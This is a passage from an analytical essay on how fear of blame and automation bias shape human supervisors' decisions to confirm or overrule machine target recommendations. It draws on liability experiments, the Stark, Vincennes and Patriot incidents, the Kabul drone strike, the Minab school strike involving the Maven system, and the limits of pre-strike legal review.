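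Time pressure could also lead the supervisor who fears missed threats to skip the check. With missed threats weighted four times as heavily, checking is no longer worthwhile if more than about 42 per cent of the threats it would have confirmed get through during the delay. That could easily happen with incoming missiles, but probably not with parked lorries.

These figures depend on the second check being independent, which the Patriot crew's IFF query was not.

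### Blame for overruling a machine

The machine's call may also change F and M. If investigators are more forgiving of a wrongful attack that a machine recommended, F falls. If they are harsher about a missed threat that the machine had flagged, M rises. Suppose F and M would otherwise be equal, so the threshold is 50 per cent and the supervisor refuses at 32 per cent. If the recorded call halves F and doubles M, the threshold drops to 20 per cent and the supervisor confirms on the same evidence.

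The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

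Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts whose opinions often decide such cases in Germany. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
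|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The published average for German doctors who judged acceptance of a non-standard dose is 60.07, an obvious misprint. The paper's other figures imply 6.07.)

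In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it, and the difference was the same for the non-standard dose. The treatment and the harm were the same in each comparison, so participants were reacting to whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI was wrong in the versions where the doctor accepted its advice and right in those where the doctor rejected it. Participants were therefore more lenient towards doctors who followed wrong advice than towards those who rejected correct advice.

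In the 2023 American sample, the difference in the same comparison was only 0.42 points. The later experiment worded its question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Among the Germans, the AI's agreement with the doctor made a clear difference to doctors' judgments only for the non-standard dose, and to other adults' judgments only for the standard dose.

Radiology is a closer parallel to a missed threat. In an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, people considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality more culpable if an AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, who led the research, warned that this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports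 that mock jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way the radiologist worked with the AI affected perceived liability. According to Penn State's summary, radiologists were seen as less liable when they read the scan twice. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, notes that nobody yet knows whether two readings would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

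Following a machine's advice can reduce blame in other fields too. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes experiments on apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. A human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility by about as much.

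### From hospitals to weapons

A supervisor who refuses a correct hostile call is in much the same position as the radiologist, because the log shows that the machine was right and a person overruled it. If investigators react as the mock jurors did, a recorded call makes refusal harder to defend and confirmation easier to defend. Both effects lower the supervisor's threshold for confirming.

The medical findings may not apply to war, for several reasons. Both medical errors harm the same patient, whereas a wrongful attack kills strangers or allies and a missed threat may kill the investigators' own colleagues. The doctor in the experiment also had time to think. Investigators might excuse someone who trusted a machine because they had only ten seconds to decide, or they might expect more doubt from someone aiming a weapon at people than from someone prescribing a drug.

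Military investigators judge members of their own profession, as the German doctors did. Those doctors were more lenient overall than the American adults, but they still judged a colleague more harshly for rejecting standard advice. People judging their own profession may therefore be more lenient overall but still treat overruling a machine differently from following it.

Telling investigators how often the machine's hostile calls are wrong might help. In the worked example, an investigator who knows only that the machine detects 90 per cent of hostile tracks may think that refusing its call was reckless. The refusal would be much easier to understand if the investigator also knew that two in three of the machine's hostile calls are wrong.

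Recording the supervisor's reasons might also help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that they give a reason other than the advice itself. Supervisors would have to record a reason for either choice, so refusing would not be more work than agreeing.

### Feeling less responsible

Blame can also come from one's own conscience. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. A grid showed groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies.

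The cadets worked with three levels of help, and after each they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 when they had only a visual aid for judging distances, 72 when they also saw a risk scale, and 59 when the system recommended whether to attack. But the share of trials in which they attacked did not change significantly. Neither did an indirect measure of their sense of control, based on their estimates of the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone.

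The threshold formula suggests one reason attacks might stay the same. If a machine's involvement makes people feel less guilty about both errors, F and M fall together and the threshold does not move. But checking becomes less worthwhile because it takes the same effort and prevents less guilt. On this reasoning, a weaker sense of responsibility would reduce checking without increasing attacks.

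The Belgian experiment could not test this, because the system always recommended the option with the lower expected losses, so the cadets had no bad advice to catch. They could also work out the better option themselves. Attacking with a 40 per cent risk to ten allies would kill four on average, fewer than the five lost by waiting, while a 30 per cent risk to 20 allies would kill six. The system may therefore have had little room to influence how often they attacked.

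### Judging with the result in view

A supervisor can check carefully and still be wrong. In the worked example, the supervisor confirms 500 attacks after a second check, and 95 of them (19 per cent) hit harmless targets. Investigators are likely to examine those 95 attacks and not the other 405.

Two biases can then distort their judgement. With hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out think it was more predictable than it was. An investigator might believe the track should have looked only 40 per cent likely to be hostile, when the evidence supported 81 per cent. With outcome bias, people think worse of a decision because it ended badly, even if they accept that the odds were good. An investigator with this bias would agree on the 81 per cent and still condemn the supervisor.

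*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested outcome bias in judgments of military decisions. Laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience read written descriptions of the decisions. Knowing the result, especially harm to civilians, influenced how they judged the decision. Expertise reduced the bias somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than the lawyers.

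Outcome bias makes checking less attractive. In the earlier example, the supervisor who fears blame for wrongful attacks saves only 25 units out of 450 by making the second check. If investigators blamed people only for careless decisions, a proper check would remove nearly all the blame, whatever happened next. The more investigators judge by results, the less blame a check removes, and refusing every call starts to look safer again.

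### The reasonable commander

The law of war tries to prevent this by requiring investigators to judge a commander on the information available at the time. The principle goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose forces burned homes across northern Norway and forced out the inhabitants in late 1944. He argued that this was necessary to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him of the charges connected with the devastation.

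Nobuo Hayashi explains in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2023) that a mistake today must be both honest and reasonable to be excused. Attackers act unreasonably if they err because they failed to check the accuracy of available information. A supervisor who had time for a second check could not rely on the machine's call alone, so the standard rewards checking if investigators apply it properly.

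Rendulic's trial was a poor example of judging a commander by what he knew at the time. Historians who worked with Hayashi concluded that Rendulic had not thought it necessary to devastate the whole region. The idea came from the Nazi administrator of Norway, who had political reasons, and Hitler ordered it. The judges accepted Rendulic's explanation without examining what he had known at different times and places. In trying to avoid hindsight, they may have accepted a justification he constructed afterwards. Logs of what a supervisor saw and checked would make such a justification harder to sustain.

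The law sets no fixed threshold of certainty for attacking. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. This resembles F/(F + M), but with F as the harm to civilians and M as the military loss, rather than the blame a supervisor expects for each error. Blame distorts a supervisor's threshold to the extent that it is out of proportion to these harms.

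Schmitt and two colleagues also argued in 2016 that commanders must presume a person is a civilian when most of the evidence points that way. At 32 per cent, most of the evidence does point that way. On this view, if the harmless tracks are civilians, a supervisor who confirms every hostile call to avoid blame for missed threats would be breaking the law. The American law-of-war manual adopted a presumption of civilian status in 2023, and the U.S. Department of Defense says the update also covers the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Some lawyers feared that the presumption would make troops too cautious.

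The reasonable-commander standard corrects the biases only partly. Investigators who know the result must still decide what was reasonable, and Broude and Levy's participants let the result influence that kind of judgement. The standard also mainly protects people who attack. A supervisor who reasonably held fire and let a missile through answers mostly to commanders and comrades, who may judge by results. If the law reduces blame for honest but wrongful attacks and leaves blame for missed threats unchanged, supervisors could confirm attacks more readily.

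What counts as reasonable may also change. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes the test of reasonableness as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, and warns that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations may lose the ability to judge for themselves. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept an AI's advice would strengthen as using AI became more common. By analogy, if most competent commanders start confirming whatever the software flags, a supervisor who does the same will look reasonable, unless investigators insist on the duty to check.

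The standard also matters to supervisors only if they expect somebody to apply it. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the authorisation level for lethal force, fired inspectors general and dismantled a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces have since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. If supervisors now expect fewer questions about dead civilians but as many as before about missed threats, the formula predicts a lower threshold. The deaths do not confirm that prediction, because the administration also broadened the categories of people and things that its forces may target.

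## What do inquiries into mistaken attacks show?

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The US Navy punished the captain for failing to defend the ship. If blame for missed threats lowers the threshold for firing, this punishment should have made other American warship captains readier to fire. Less than fourteen months after the attack, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, in the same region, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

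### Stark and Vincennes

An American radar plane had warned the Stark about the Iraqi jet, and the ship tracked it and twice asked it by radio to identify itself. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its pilots often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. The crew seem to have assumed that this pilot was doing the same. They left the ship's last-ditch defence, a radar-guided gun that can fire automatically, on standby. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official investigation, concluded that the ship could have defended itself. The captain and the officer in charge of the control room received reprimands that ended their careers.

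The Stark's crew may therefore have committed prematurely, but to the reading that the jet was harmless.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Intelligence had warned the crew of Iranian F-14 fighters there. Someone checked the airline timetable but failed to match the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

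People often say that Aegis, the ship's combat system, identified the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared what the crew reported with what the system had recorded:

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type civil aircraft use |
| Height shortly before firing | About 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,000 feet, climbing |
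| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Aegis measured the aircraft's movements and picked up its IFF replies, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The civil-type code did not prove that it was civilian, because military aircraft can transmit that code too.

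Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the IFF equipment pointed there while the airliner flew away. He found no equipment fault that would explain the reports of a descent. He attributed them to "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members who already believed they were watching an F-14 unconsciously misinterpreted later information to fit that belief. The display made this easier because it gave the aircraft's altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings.

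In this case, people made the hostile classification and the machine's data contradicted it, so automation bias is a poor description of the mistake. Premature commitment describes it well, since the correct height was on a screen in the room before Rogers fired.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, connected the Vincennes to the Stark in his review of Fogarty's findings. He wrote that after the Stark, commanders had received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that a captain need not wait to be shot at and had a clear duty to protect the ship. This change in orders is not evidence that Rogers feared the Stark captain's fate. But any captain in the Gulf that summer would have known of that fate, and it is reasonable to infer that it made the consequences of missing a threat seem worse.

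Even so, fear of blame explains only part of what happened. It could have lowered Rogers's threshold for firing, but he was also working from false information, and the people who misread the height were less likely than he was to be held accountable if the ship were lost. He considered firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away, while the ship broadcast warnings. The delay did not help, because nobody used it to compare the reported descent with the recorded heights.

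The Pentagon punished nobody, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci set aside even a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the Vincennes's air defence. A later captain comparing the two cases might conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to a career, although the Vincennes crew were in a gunfight at the time, which made their mistake easier to excuse.

### The Patriot's second victim

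The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado in March 2003 acted on a machine's classification. Ten days later, Patriots destroyed another friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a battalion headquarters saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered its launchers made ready. One battery was set to fire automatically. Once its launchers were ready, it fired at a missile that did not exist, and the interceptors hit White's jet.

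The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, whereas White was killed under an arrangement closer to one in which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. The headquarters may have thought of readying the launchers as a way to keep its options open, but that order was the last human decision before the launch.

By then the Tornado's loss was public knowledge, so the crews had reason to expect questions about friendly fire. They also had reason to fear missing a missile aimed at the troops they protected. White's death shows that a recent, well-known mistake was not enough to prevent another, but it leaves open whether the Tornado's loss had made crews more careful, because an attack they called off would have attracted much less notice.

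In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance, focusing on the system rather than on individuals. It found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic, that operators were trained to trust the software, and that the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment performed poorly. It counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real missile. At that ratio, misclassifying even a very small share of friendly flights could produce as many false alarms as genuine attacks.

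### Eight hours in Kabul

Lack of time cannot explain the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. American forces followed a white Corolla by drone for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in a family's courtyard. They killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, including seven children.

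In this case, machines supplied the video and people interpreted it. They mistook Ahmadi's stops for an attacker's errands and the water containers he loaded for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to errors in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also reported that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss for someone not looking for one.

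This is probably the clearest well-documented case of premature commitment. The team had hours to test other explanations for what Ahmadi did that day, and a closer look at one of his stops, the aid organisation's office, might have supplied one. Instead, as they kept watching, they fitted more of what they saw to their original theory.

Everyone involved would have known that their commanders most dreaded a second bombing. Coming after a specific warning, it would have brought severe blame, whereas the scrutiny that followed a mistaken strike was harder to foresee. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous", and the military admitted the mistake only after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's movements. Said found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The case is consistent with the idea that fear of missing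 a threat hastens commitment. However, Said attributed the mistake to how the team interpreted the evidence, and a team that cared only about preventing another massacre could have made the same mistake without thinking about an inquiry.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has named at least 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor later lowered the figure to 156.

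The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Anyone relying on older records could have taken it for part of the base.

The Pentagon has released no findings from its investigation. Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). By July, investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of it, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said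 officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that the findings were still unreleased three weeks after the vote.

Independently of the Pentagon's report, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the US government rejected the report (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). In March, the New York Times reported a preliminary American finding that US forces were responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited this finding as evidence that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions.

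The information about AI's role comes from anonymous people involved in the internal review. They told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps draw up target lists, then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

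Former officials and others familiar with the operation, however, told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame, as summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The two accounts can be reconciled. Somebody failed to update a record, software turned the record into a recommendation, and people accepted it. Each of these steps may have been necessary for the strike.

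If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's recommendation mostly repeated the old record. A planner who saw the site listed as a military facility and then saw Maven recommend it might have mistaken this for agreement between two sources. The Patriot crew's unanswered IFF query was similarly weak as confirmation.

Three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one target as a school. If these accounts are accurate, the planners committed prematurely, because they had evidence in time and did not use it. Both choices sped up the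 work when they seem to have accepted a computer's recommendation and disregarded a computer's warning, so they were not simply obeying machines.

The published accounts do not show whether Maven's software analysed images of the building or only retrieved its record, how long anybody spent reviewing it, or whether planners would have chosen the site without Maven. They also do not show what questions the planners expected to face. The Pentagon had cut staff who might have asked some of those questions. According to the letter, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time member. Bloomberg's sources said such specialists did not assess the school before the strike.

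No findings have been published, so there is no official account of who made the mistake or whether anybody will be punished. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. Planners later in the war may therefore have learned of the disaster long before they learned of any consequences for it. That early knowledge would presumably do more to discourage mistakes if they cared mainly about the children than if they cared mainly about being blamed.

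Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing work.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether software like Maven makes mistakes more common. In *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at a base there. Civilian harm increased afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

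This comparison does not establish that Maven caused the increase. Information about which strikes used the software remains classified, so the analysis must treat every strike after its arrival as potentially affected. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and strikes became more frequent. More attacks under looser rules could have harmed more civilians with or without AI. The comparison still weakens confident claims that better detection makes war safer for bystanders, at least for the software's early form.

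Shabibi also describes a case in which a machine flagged people whom the human observers had missed. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

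The software may have been right that a vehicle was there, but the commander still had to judge who was in it. During a raid, when everybody is watching for enemy reinforcements, an alert that a vehicle is approaching could easily feel like a warning that it is hostile.

### The attacks that nobody investigates

Investigators usually study only the decisions that ended in a mistaken attack, so their cases cannot show how often accountability helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 crews are told that a harmless aircraft is hostile, and 900 of them expect an inquiry if they fire on it by mistake. Eighteen of those 900 crews fire, as do ten of the 100 who expect no inquiry. The crews who expected an inquiry fired less often, at 2 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But investigators who study only the 28 attacks would find that crews who expected an inquiry carried out 18 of them,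 which could make accountability seem to increase the risk.

Calculating those percentages requires knowing about the 972 crews who held fire, and few of them would appear in any report. The Vincennes inquiry contains a rare exception, which is on record only because the Vincennes fired. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had been following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and it was not emitting radar signals.

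In September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's early-warning computer reported American nuclear missiles on their way, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s. By Petrov's account, his superiors investigated and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

Motives are even harder to recover than decisions. Investigators can compare a reported altitude with a recording, as Fogarty did, but no recording shows whether an officer was thinking about a court martial. Witnesses describe their reasoning after they know the result and when an honest answer might harm them. Somebody who fired partly to avoid blame would have good reason to remember only the danger to the ship. Investigators also have hindsight, and they may overlook things. Maclean (2017), in *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, re-examined a 1994 incident in which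 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He argues that the pilots' choice of IFF mode was critical and that every official investigation and trial missed its significance.

The cases also differ in too many ways to serve as an experiment. Between the Stark and Vincennes incidents, the rules of engagement changed, American forces fought Iran's navy, and an Iranian mine nearly sank another US frigate. Any of these could have made a captain more ready to fire, even if the Navy had never punished anyone over the Stark.

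## What does legal review before a strike change?

Investigators examine a strike after it has happened, but a military lawyer can question an identification while there is still time to correct it. How much the lawyer can do depends mainly on how long the decision takes.

| | Planned strike | Fleeting target | Immediate self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | A lawyer on the commander's staff | A lawyer on duty in the operations centre | Usually nobody, though lawyers helped to write the rules |
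| What the lawyer sees | The target's file, with images, intelligence and an estimate of civilian harm | Live video, radio reports and any existing file | Nothing until afterwards |
| Time available | Days to months | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Who decides | A commander senior enough for the expected harm | The commander on duty | The crew or its commander |

American forces plan strikes in a six-phase cycle. It starts with the commander's objectives and guidance on targets, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*. Analysts then develop the targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides, units carry out the attack and analysts assess the result.

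During target development, intelligence analysts first vet the target by testing the intelligence behind it. The staff then validate it by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Lawyers contribute mostly to validation. By then the analysts have accepted the target's identification, so a lawyer who is short of time may treat it as settled.

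Suppose software has classified a warehouse as a rocket workshop. A lawyer with a week to review the strike can ask how old the images are and whether anybody has looked for an innocent explanation for the lorries outside. If the answers are poor, the analysts can send a drone for another look. They lose little by revising the classification, because the warehouse will still be there.

If a lorry leaves the warehouse and the software marks it as carrying rockets, the lawyer in the operations centre can still ask who saw the loading, but the lorry may reach a crowded town before anybody answers. The supervisor has probably also called the lorry hostile by then, so the lawyer's question might prompt defensive bolstering rather than a second look. Still, a lawyer can see signs of a mistake within minutes, as the legal officer who noticed friendly tracks during the Gettysburg incident did, though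 this did not save the jet.

A crew cannot consult anyone when a missile is approaching. The standing American rules let forces defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and the crew must decide whether it faces either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. A lawyer could have changed that decision only beforehand, for example by persuading commanders to require another check.

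Commanders have some choice over which of these processes applies. US Central Command described the 2021 Kabul strike as self-defence, although the team had followed the car for about eight hours. Calling a strike self-defence implies that there was no time for questions, even when there was plenty.

### The lawyer as an audience

A lawyer who independently examines the identification could make the supervisor more self-critical, as Tetlock found with people who had to answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. The supervisor would not know which weaknesses the lawyer might find, so would have a reason to look for them first.

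A lawyer who only checks that the file is complete gives the supervisor much less reason to do so. The file needs a classification, an estimate of civilian harm and the right signatures, and it can have all of these even when the target has been wrongly classified as hostile. The lawyer's approval may still protect the supervisor later, because investigators can treat it as a sign that the commander acted reasonably.

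Legal review could even make mistakes more common if supervisors check less carefully because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly labels 20 targets as hostile. A supervisor working alone catches 12 of these errors, leaving 8. A supervisor who knows that a lawyer will also look checks less carefully and catches only 8, leaving 12. If the lawyer examines the evidence and catches half of those, 6 errors remain, fewer than the 8 left without a lawyer. But if the lawyer checks only the paperwork and catches one, 11 remain.

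Some critics think AI already provides this kind of cover. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, warns that AI can become a "permission structure" for attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*, a legal scholar argues that people increasingly use the law of war to justify destruction rather than to protect civilians. Both writers are arguing about incentives, and neither measures how often a lawyer's approval has replaced someone's own checking.

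An older experiment with pilots suggests, by analogy, that a lawyer may question a target file less if software has filled it in. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the experiment, a simulation in which a checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down a healthy engine during an engine fire. When the checklist was automated, 75 per cent of pilots complied, compared with 25 per cent when it was a traditional one.

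Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, where people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they know about it and follow the machine anyway. A lawyer could correct the weak kind fairly easily by asking "what else did you look at?" To correct the strong kind, the lawyer would have to persuade the supervisor that the contrary evidence deserves more weight than the machine's output, which is harder for someone without training in intelligence.

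### How lawyers judge

The best-known experiment on expert judgement in this area concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military gain. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople in *Unreliable Protection*. The sample was 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

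The experts and officers responded to the factors that should matter, and the laypeople did so less well. But the experts were far from agreeing among themselves, and so were the officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

Because of this disagreement, a supervisor who doesn't know the lawyer on duty cannot easily predict the lawyer's view on proportionality, so here too the lawyer is an unknown audience. After six months with the same lawyer, the supervisor may know roughly how many deaths that lawyer will accept, and could start presenting estimates that fit. If several lawyers are available, someone who wants approval might also wait for the most lenient. All of this is inference, since the experiment did not observe anyone preparing a case for a lawyer.

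*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, drew a narrower conclusion and suggested concentrating on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. That would make commanders accountable for how they decide, which is easier to check than whether they accepted the right number of deaths.

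How many deaths are acceptable is partly a question of values, though, and lawyers who disagree about that might still agree on a question of fact, such as whether a lorry carries rockets. They might also all miss the same factual mistake. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* offers some indirect evidence about how lawyers handle facts. It compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal expertise. Gruesome descriptions and physical arousal influenced the judges and attorneys less than the others, but all three groups overestimated damage that somebody had caused on purpose.

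A lawyer might therefore stay calmer than others when a commander fears a massacre, yet still see more danger in a lorry once somebody has attributed hostile intent to it. Both analogies are loose, because civilian lawyers in a study have no attack to stop. Neither experiment tested whether a lawyer can recognise a wrong identification, let alone one supplied by a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

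### A thousand targets in a day

ABC 17 News reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Maven Smart System changed targeting by putting detections into one workflow for commanders to consider. Staff had previously moved them by hand between eight or nine systems.

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says this is ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. In a sworn statement described in the same article, Stanley's office said a version of the chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows that supported attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in that war, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion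 piece that calls for a pause in using such systems after grave civilian harm.

If the number of targets grows tenfold and the legal staff doesn't grow, lawyers have a tenth of the time to review each one. Suppose 20 lawyers each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 240 hours. They can spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on each target if there are 100 a day, but only a little over 14 minutes if there are 1,000, including the time to read the file.

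The real figure could be better or worse. Military planners often prepare files on fixed sites long before a war, so lawyers may have reviewed many of the 1,000 targets in advance. But an earlier review helps only if the facts are still true, as the outdated record of the school in Minab shows. Lawyers can also spend seconds on a radar station in the desert and an hour on a building in a city, if somebody has correctly identified both.

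A lawyer with 14 minutes might concentrate on whatever the file makes easy to check. Just Security points out that people may receive target nominations without knowing how the software produced them or how often it is wrong. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Maven has presumably improved a great deal since, but a lawyer would need current accuracy figures for similar terrain and weather to know when to ask for more evidence.

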